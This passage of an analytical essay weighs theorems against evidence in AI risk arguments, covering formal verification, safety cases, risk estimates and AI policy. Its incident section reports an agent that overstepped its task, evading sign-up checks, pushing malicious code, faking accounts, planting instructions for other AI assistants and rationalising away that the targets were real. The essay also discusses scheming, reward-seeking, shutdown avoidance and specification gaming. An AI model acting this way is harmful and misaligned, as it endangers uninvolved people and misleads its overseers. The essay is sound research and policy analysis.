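Ammann notes that AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 by writing proofs that a computer could check. Much larger proofs have since become far easier to produce. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents directed by one researcher wrote it in 11 days, Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes a computer-checked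 version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff finished it in 24 days.

Mathematicians had long agreed on what to prove for both theorems. Fermat's Last Theorem fits in one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. The classification takes longer to state because it lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions. A mistake in a definition could lead the computer to check the wrong theorem, but experts can compare the definitions with decades of published work. These successes are strong evidence that AI can find difficult proofs, but they are not evidence that it can model a power grid, because neither theorem needs a world model.

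Verified software is a better test. Ammann's letter cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, which tested whether standard AI models could write verified code. Their success rates in the three proof languages tested were 82%, 44% and 27%. The benchmark supplied the specifications, so these rates don't measure how well AI can write them.

A more realistic example is zlib, a compression library that almost every computer uses. In 2026 a team at the Lean FRO, which develops the proof language Lean, used general-purpose AI to translate zlib into Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This property is important and takes one sentence to state, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. A full specification would also have to cover the file format, the response to corrupted files, and perhaps how much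 smaller files should get.

AI can reduce the work of writing specifications. It could point out that a program that does nothing satisfies the zlib property, and suggest a further requirement. When a verified program replaces an old one, AI can also infer a specification from the existing code and its tests, but it may treat an old security flaw as intended behavior and reproduce it.

Someone must still judge whether the specification matches what people want, because a proof checker cannot. Ammann writes that getting specifications and their assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". According to the 2026 thesis, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. ARIA is funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. Drafting a specification probably takes less work than it used to, but there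 is no sign that the work needed to be confident in it has fallen nearly as much.

World models of physical systems have probably benefited least from AI. AI can write equations for a power grid quickly, but whether disturbances stay below 0.05 hertz depends on weather, equipment and customers. Showing that they do requires measurements, including data on rare failures, which a faster theorem prover can't supply. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help more with proofs than with modelling, and the evidence so far supports this.

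Making proofs easier to produce can also make gaps in a specification more dangerous. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder to exploit than a set of tests, because the code must meet the specification in every case. The checker stops an AI from passing off code that violates the specification, but the AI can still exploit what the specification leaves out. If developers asked for the fastest program with the zlib property, an AI could deliver one that does nothing, along with a valid proof.

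Developers may be able to spread the work of writing careful specifications and world models over many AI systems by reusing them, as Dalrymple and colleagues expect. This should work well for a compression format, which rarely changes. A power grid changes whenever operators add equipment or customers change their habits, so its world model would need repeated checks even if every new proof took no effort.

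## How to separate what is proved from what is conjectured

The power-grid controller had a valid proof, but one failed power station could make its world model wrong. Each of the nine cases combines a theorem with at least one linking assumption that the theorem doesn't cover.

| Case | Proved result | Linking assumption | Can anyone check it? | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
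| Generalization bounds | A model's average error is close to its training error | Deployment resembles the training data | Partly, by sampling from deployment | Tests on fresh cases, especially rare and dangerous ones |
| Regret bounds | A learner loses little reward if no mistake is permanent or a safe mentor helps it | The environment has no traps, or the mentor almost never fails | Partly, though new kinds of trap leave no record | Rates of irreversible actions and of mentors' errors |
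| Power-seeking | Keeping options open is optimal for most permutations of any reward function | Training picks goals much as a random permutation would | Not yet, because nobody can reliably read a model's goals | Shutdown tests in situations unlike training |
| Wrong objective | Almost every proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order | Training pushes the proxy far enough to cause a large loss | Partly, where someone can measure the true reward | Proxy and true reward, tracked together as optimization increases |
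| Scheming | A Bayesian learner favors solutions with low free energy | Real training resembles this learner, and schemers have lower free energy | Not yet | Estimates of λ for a schemer and an aligned model |
| Reward-seeking | Idealized training reaches the highest reward, whatever the motive | Real training gives an advantage to reasoning about the grader | Partly, in small experiments | Tests of beliefs about graders on more training runs |
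| Impossibility | No algorithm correctly judges the safety of every program | Developers need a correct answer for every program | Yes, by asking what they need | The share of useful programs that a cautious checker rejects |
| Bengio's harm bound | The most cautious plausible theory very probably doesn't understate the risk | The true theory is on the list | Only for small, closed tasks | Accuracy of forecasts about rare harms |
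| Guaranteed Safe AI | A system meets its specification in the world model | The world model allows for everything that can happen, and the specification captures what people want | Partly, by measurement and expert review | Records of disturbances and near misses |

The theorems also differ in what they describe. A generalization bound can apply to a model that someone has trained, though often only to a compressed copy of it. The results on scheming and reward-seeking describe simplified versions of training. The original power-seeking theorems assume an agent that already follows an optimal policy, so they don't describe training at all. Rice's theorem covers all possible programs, so it implies very little about any particular one.

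### Five checks on an argument that cites a theorem

A reader can begin by restating the theorem with its *quantifiers*, words such as "every", "some" and "most" that fix which cases it covers. Rice's theorem implies that for every checker there is some program that it misjudges. Reversing the order gives the false claim that there is some program that every checker misjudges. If one checker always answers "safe" and another always answers "unsafe", one of them is right about any given program. Both checkers are useless, but because they exist, the theorem can't prove that any particular AI system is impossible to judge.

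It also helps to list the linking assumptions separately from the theorem. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that Bengio's harm bound needs more than realizability. The theories must also form a list, which may be infinite, and each must give a probability to harm as a well-defined yes-or-no event. Designers can build the system so that its theories form a list. Defining harm precisely enough remains an open problem for harms described in ordinary language, and realizability is a claim about the world. The critique examines whether anyone can establish each assumption without already having the safety that the theorem was supposed to provide.

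Another check is whether the same reasoning would also prove something absurd. The strict counting argument for scheming fails this check, because it would also prove that neural networks can't generalize. A defender can name an assumption that holds for scheming but not for generalization, and that assumption then goes on the list. Failing the check discredits the inference, but the conclusion may still be true.

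Arguments about flawed objectives often move from "some loss" to "catastrophe" without a further premise. Thorstad notes that an AI system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. An argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger kind of misalignment, such as a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or one that values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. The theorem that almost every proxy is hackable doesn't distinguish either of these cases from the green tea example.

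The last check is to derive a prediction that could turn out to be false. If an agent's goals were random permutations, it would avoid shutdown more often as the number of other lasting outcomes grew, from 75% of the time with three to 99% with 99. Researchers could vary the number of outcomes in a simulated task. If the agent avoided shutdown equally often each time, the permutation count would be a poor predictor of its behavior, even though the theorem would still be true.

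### Combining theorems, measurements and guesses

Risk assessors rarely have one kind of evidence for every step. They can combine different kinds by expressing each as a conditional probability. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a guardrail limits the risk of harm to 1% if its list of theories includes the true one. An assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that it does, and estimates from similar systems that the risk is 20% if it doesn't. The overall risk is then at most

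0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6%

The 1% comes from a proof, the 60% from judgment and the 20% from measurements of other systems. A better theorem that lowered the 1% to 0.1% would reduce the total only to about 8.1%. Evidence that raised the 60% to 90% would reduce the total to 2.9%, so in this example work on the linking assumption could lower the total far more than a sharper proof.

The same arithmetic shows what happens when someone mistakes a conjecture for a theorem. Carlsmith's six credences from 2021 multiply to

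0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1%

| Change to the credences | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Treat power-seeking as proved (65% becomes 100%) | 7.9% |
| Treat alignment difficulty as proved (40% becomes 100%) | 12.8% |
| Treat both as proved | 19.8% |
| Treat either as false because nobody has proved it | 0% |

It is a mistake to treat the power-seeking theorems as proof of the power-seeking premise, because the premise includes over a trillion dollars of damage, which no theorem about permutations implies. The last row shows the opposite mistake, which removes the whole risk in one step.

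### Whether the probabilities are good enough for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of estimate as a basis for policy. In a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to get a probability: from past records, as insurers do for car accidents; from theory, as astronomers do when they use physics to calculate an asteroid's path; and from subjective judgment. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable record and no established theory, so only subjective judgment is left.

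Forecasters' records on other questions can't fully make up for this. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that the essay discusses, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median for forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%. Across 100 independent events of this kind, the probability that none would happen is about 5% if each has a 3% chance, and about 68% if each has a 0.38% chance. Seeing none happen would therefore favor the lower figure by about 14 to 1, but no one can observe repeated trials of human extinction.

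Disagreements about individual premises also compound, because Carlsmith multiplies their probabilities. If reasonable people could put each of the three premises from alignment difficulty to disempowerment anywhere between 20% and 80%, the final probability could range from 0.4% to 25%, even with the other three credences unchanged.

One reply is that governments have to act under uncertainty anyway. A regulator that ignores a risk is treating it as small, whether or not it writes down a number. Scott Alexander had defended probabilities for one-off events a few months earlier, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, arguing in part that a number expresses a degree of belief more clearly than words like "unlikely". Uncertainty also counts against confident reassurance. A reader commenting on Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, an article about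 Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, thought both sides were avoiding the uncomfortable answer that no one knows.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against a policy that would be justified at a risk of 5% but not at 0.5%. It is much weaker against using the six premises to find out where people disagree, because that doesn't require trusting the product of their probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor measures that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. Examples in Understanding AI include regulating laboratories that synthesize viruses more tightly and keeping power plants' control systems off the internet.

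Their book argues that researchers can only speculate about how to control a future superintelligence: "Until such AI is actually built, we just can't know for sure." That is true of the last steps in Carlsmith's argument, but earlier steps concern tendencies that researchers can already look for in existing models.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A common format breaks it into claims, arguments and evidence. Narrower claims support the main claim, an argument explains why they imply it, and evidence supports each of the narrowest claims.

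A theorem enters a safety case as an argument. In the power-grid example, the main claim is that the frequency stays within 0.2 hertz of its target. The proof derives this from three narrower claims:

- The grid starts within the limit.
- The network at least halves any deviation each second.
- Disturbances never exceed 0.05 hertz per second.

A sensor reading can support the first claim, and a verifier's output can support the second, but supporting the third takes years of records from the grid. The proof replaces testing only for the step from these three claims to the main claim.

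The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has worked on safety cases for AI since 2024. One of its early templates covers the argument that a model is not capable enough to do serious damage in cyberattacks. Theorems have a larger role in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by AISI researchers. It concerns an AI agent that might sabotage research inside an AI company. Developers would train the agent through debates in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The case rests on four claims:

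- The agent has become good at debating.
- Being good at debating implies being mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
- The deployment can tolerate some errors.

Theorems about idealized debates can support the second claim. The fourth claim depends on where the company uses the agent, which no theorem about debate can settle.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases, a review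 before a model moves from research to internal use, and another review before release.

Critics of safety cases warn that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The engineer Nancy Leveson has raised this objection to using safety cases in regulation. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The fleet had a safety case, but in 2006 one of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed the dangers that led to the fire.

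A theorem could make this problem worse. A computer-checked proof is probably the most impressive part of any safety case that contains one, so reviewers may give less attention to an assumption about disturbances that has only a single sentence of support. Assigning separate reviewers to look for ways the linking assumptions could fail would reduce that danger.

### A scenario that became an observation

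In July 2026, AISI observed an AI agent attacking uninvolved people to finish its task, which had previously been a hypothetical failure scenario. The observation was enough to show that this could happen, without a theorem.

According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the internet. The technical report, as quoted in a blog post the following day by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), lists 19 such actions, all unsuccessful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off.

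The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small test network. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that a misconfigured instruction put the intended route off limits, which made the task very difficult or impossible within the rules. In the worst run, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine on the network contacted GitHub, a site where developers share code. It found a project that it believed the machine downloaded software from, but the project's developers had nothing to do with the test.

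Mythos 5 got past GitHub's sign-up checks by hiding its location. It then submitted malicious code to the project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

During the run, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether an honest mistake explained the attack by replaying it with simulated tools and no internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of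 scope. It still continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model's reasons were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers who use such assistants also have these files. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid reasons only for the conclusion that the target was simulated. They interpret this as "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to complete assigned tasks.

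These replays weaken Thorstad's argument, which is based on the sensible answers that language models give to moral questions. Mythos 5 could also give the right answer when asked, but it acted differently while working on the task.

The replays also matter for safety cases that rely on monitoring a model's written reasoning. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in a similar incident at the company, because the model's invalid reasoning appeared to justify its actions.

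One run shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often models will. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but that rate is for one exercise with a faulty instruction, and ordinary users rarely put a model in that position. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise.

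| Developer | Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The behavior therefore occurs in models from more than one company, at least in simulated hacking challenges. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. A low rate can also be misleading. When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, the main stated reason was practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier.

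The incident supports Carlsmith's argument with direct evidence that a model may seek unauthorized access to other people's computers as a means to an assigned goal. Informal arguments for instrumental convergence rely on the same mechanism, though the incident shows it only on a small scale. The attack failed, and nothing in the investigation suggests that Mythos 5 was seeking power beyond the exercise or scheming. The incident adds little support for the last two premises, disempowerment and catastrophe.

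It also doesn't settle how hard alignment is. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, which could mean that training had largely fixed the problem. But they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if the newer models took the situation to be real.

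## What confusing the two costs in research and policy

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about models like Mythos 5 before anyone knows how hard alignment is. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would avert $100 million of harm. It is worth taking if the probability of the harm is above 1%, because the expected harm it averts is then greater than its cost. Someone who mistakes a conjecture for a theorem would set the probability to 100% and pay up to $100 million for the precaution. Dismissing the harm because nobody has proved it sets the probability to 0%, which would mean rejecting the precaution at any price.

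| Cost of the precaution | True probability of the harm | Best choice | Loss from treating the harm as certain | Loss from treating it as impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | Skip it | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | Take it | 0 | 4 |
| 30 | 5% | Skip it | 25 | 0 |
| 30 | 50% | Take it | 0 | 20 |

When the precaution takes few resources, treating the harm as certain wastes at most 1 unit, while dismissing it can lose up to 99. When the precaution takes 30 units, either mistake can cause a large loss.

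Some decisions don't require an exact probability. Varying three of Carlsmith's credences between 20% and 80% gave final risks from 0.4% to 25%. If the harm is valued at 100, a precaution that costs 0.3 is worth taking at any risk in that range, while one that costs 30 never is.

How much spending a risk justifies depends on the size of the harm. People who count the loss of all future generations may put it at many millions, and then even a tiny probability justifies enormous spending. The cost also includes the good that the money could have done elsewhere. Thorstad points out that doubts about speculative future threats make work on poverty, global health and climate change more attractive.

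### Thousands of hours of proofs

The best-known account of wasted research comes from Turner, who wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". He blamed this on the assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximize reward, not on errors in the proofs. He traced the assumption to texts such as Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

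Turner thinks the assumption also led people to dismiss a useful method. Bostrom concluded from the assumption that reinforcement learning looked unpromising as a route to safe AI. By 2024, Turner considered reinforcement learning one of the best tools for aligning AI systems, and credited reinforcement learning from human feedback with making GPT-4 possible.

Turner is a good source on how he spent his own time, but his estimate that the field lost tens of thousands of researcher-hours to such errors is much less certain, because he doesn't explain how he arrived at it.

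Whether his own hours were wasted depends partly on what came of them. Krakovna and Kramar extended the theorems to trained agents, so at least some researchers thought the model worth developing. Even Thorstad's criticism benefited from the theorem's explicit assumptions, which let him identify what an argument about real systems would have to add, such as assumptions about how an agent learns and what environment it trains in. An informal claim that power is useful for most goals is harder to correct in this way.

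Turner's complaint is more persuasive about the research that followed. He asks how much research into how neural networks work internally exists mainly to catch deceptive models, and how many safety techniques assume that training motivates models to seek reward. If those assumptions are false, even sound research can address the wrong problem.

But Turner's essay also shows the danger of relying on a lack of examples. In 2024 he wrote that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. Two years later, the experiments on o3 found signs of reward-seeking. A researcher who considered the question closed would not have looked for them. Turner considered it open and wanted developers to keep testing for scheming. When a commenter described very long reinforcement learning on varied tasks, he agreed that it could be "a very bad idea".

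Funding figures are little help in estimating the cost. Thorstad cites the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, received for work on existential risks from AI. That figure shows that such work can attract a lot of money, but not how much of it pays for research, or how the research money is split between theorems and experiments.

### The charge of distraction

Many critics say that the people hurt most are those whom AI is already harming, because catastrophic scenarios take attention away from them. Milton Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a *Journal of Cyber Policy* article that reviews work from computer science, economics and philosophy, has the subtitle "The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), the Internet Governance Project's summary of an earlier version, lists three fallacies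 that Mueller finds in predictions of doom. They concern whether a machine can have general intelligence, whether it would have human goals and a drive for self-preservation, and how much power superior calculation would give it.

The objection about human goals applies to some popular accounts, but not to the power-seeking theorems, which don't assume any human instincts. An AI system also doesn't need a desire to survive to do harm. For example, Mythos 5 attacked strangers' software to carry out a task people had given it.

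Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". For example, some of the papers define dangerous AI in terms of sentience or self-awareness. Bareis and colleagues argue that the futures these papers describe can be neither proved nor disproved, only judged more or less plausible. If so, it is equally a mistake to treat them as proved or as refuted.

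Their review is good evidence about the quality of those 81 papers but weaker evidence about the risk. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and deliberately left out books and blogs, although they note that these dominate the debate. Most of the experiments on shutdown, reward-seeking and unauthorized attacks came later.

Bareis and colleagues also say that speculation about catastrophe hampers the regulation of existing harms, a claim that is so far unproven. They cite California's bill SB 1047 as an example of how existential-risk thinking influences policy. The bill shows that legislators spent time on catastrophic risks, but not that they neglected something else as a result. Better evidence would be a consumer-protection law that stalled, or a regulator that moved staff away from discrimination cases. Two federal proposals from 2026 on catastrophic risk both leave state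 child-safety laws in place, so at least on paper one concern need not displace the other. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), which reconstructs and assesses the "Distraction Argument", notes that scepticism of this kind has received little rigorous academic treatment.

The fact that a company would benefit from a rule doesn't establish its motive or show that the rule is unnecessary. This applies to the claim that AI companies exaggerate the danger to keep out competitors. Fortune (2026) reports, for example, that the investor David Sacks accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow.

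### What evidence lawmakers ask for

Thorstad argues that the current level of political concern about existential risk should rest on "a correspondingly strong argument". His examples of that concern include the UK's 2023 summit on AI safety and SB 1047. His demand is reasonable if the strength required depends on how burdensome a measure is. A summit imposes little burden, so a modest probability of serious harm could justify it. A ban on training new models would need a much stronger argument. Requiring proof in both cases would rule out worthwhile precautions.

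SB 1047 fell between these extremes. It would have required developers of advanced models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, and be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

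Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported, so he wasn't asking for proof. He also had objections unrelated to the standard of evidence. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes his complaint that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

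Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, said in a California State Senate press release that it was absurd to suggest the bill lacked an empirical basis. Both men therefore accepted that evidence should guide the law, but they disagreed about whether the existing evidence was enough. The veto message set no threshold that could have settled that disagreement.

Newsom asked a group of experts for an empirical analysis of where the most advanced models were heading, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These duties are less burdensome than liability for a catastrophe, so weaker evidence can justify them, and the reports will provide more evidence. The year's delay is a documented result of the veto, but whether SB 1047 would have prevented any harm in that time is conjecture.

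The European Union also relies heavily on assessment and reporting. Its AI Act covers "reasonably foreseeable" harms as well as actual ones, so a company can't ignore a harm just because it hasn't happened yet. A code of practice describes how developers of general-purpose models can comply. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the code is voluntary, but the European Commission has approved it and will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it. Incident reports are meant to help regulators identify and reduce risks that companies know far more about than regulators do.

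### Blocking a model

Stopping a company from releasing a model burdens it far more than requiring a report does, which is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence before blocking a release. Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that governments should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

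Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and that it involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

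Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

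In the decision example, this would mean counting the cost of 1 and leaving out the harm of 100. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the department would already have had to show that a very large harm was at stake. But the imminence requirement could exclude risks worth acting on. A 5% chance of a harm of 100 two years from now might well fail the test, although it would justify a precaution costing up to 5 today.

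Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard", but not one so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to. He compared the proposal to emergency procedures for workplace and chemical hazards. He also said that Anthropic had taken the damage thresholds from California law and was open to revising them.

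Mowshowitz answers that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He wants the government to block a model first and let the company challenge the order quickly in court. The problem of traps arises here too, because a court can't bring back a dangerous model that escapes during a month of hearings, whereas a company wrongly blocked for a month loses a month of sales.

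Mowshowitz's proposal has drawbacks too. He accepts that officials could abuse the power, especially by threatening to use it. He also says the improvised way the authorities blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 permanently damaged relations with US allies and American technology's reputation for reliability. That is his own assessment, but a rule for blocking models has to take this kind of harm into account.

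### The price of waiting

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by Bengio, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may act too late.

The example can show when waiting is better. Suppose the probability of the harm is 5%, and that after one year everyone will know whether it is coming. Taking the precaution now costs 1. If the harm can't happen within the year, waiting is much better, because there is only a 5% chance of needing the precaution and the expected cost is therefore 0.05. But if a quarter of the risk falls within that year, waiting has an expected cost of about 1.29, almost all of it from harm that happens before the year is over. Waiting is better only if less than about 19% of the risk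 falls within the year.

Turner supports rules under which discovering autonomous power-seeking would trigger specific countermeasures, but he opposes legislating as if such behavior were the probable outcome. Such rules avoid imposing unnecessary precautions, but they work only if warning signs appear early enough and someone is looking for them.

Penalties after the fact are another way to postpone the cost. In 2024 Anthropic proposed that SB 1047 hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of prescribing how to prevent them, partly because catastrophes were "still hypothetical" (quoted in *Re: Anthropic’s suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a LessWrong discussion). Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but the incentive weakens once the possible damage exceeds what a company could pay.

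A period without warning signs is some evidence of safety. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tests the argument that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity against the record of 2023 to 2025. Suppose someone in 2023 put the probability of this danger at 10%, and thought clear warning signs had a 50% chance of appearing by 2025 if the danger was real and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Seeing no signs should lower their estimate to about 5.8%, which is still enough to justify a precaution costing 1. Seeing clear signs should raise it to about 36%.

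Warnings can also arrive soon after people have pointed to their absence. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes several incidents in 2026 in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. How much these incidents should raise the estimated probability of an existential catastrophe depends on how likely they would be even if AI never became that dangerous.

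Reassurance based on a lack of evidence can quickly go out of date. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) recognized that existential risk would eventually need attention but welcomed policymakers' shift towards more urgent problems. It stated that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time to solve alignment. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions while a separate coding agent ran them, and it used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. Present harms may still deserve most of a regulator's budget, but regulators can no longer justify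 that by assuming AI is far from doing research.
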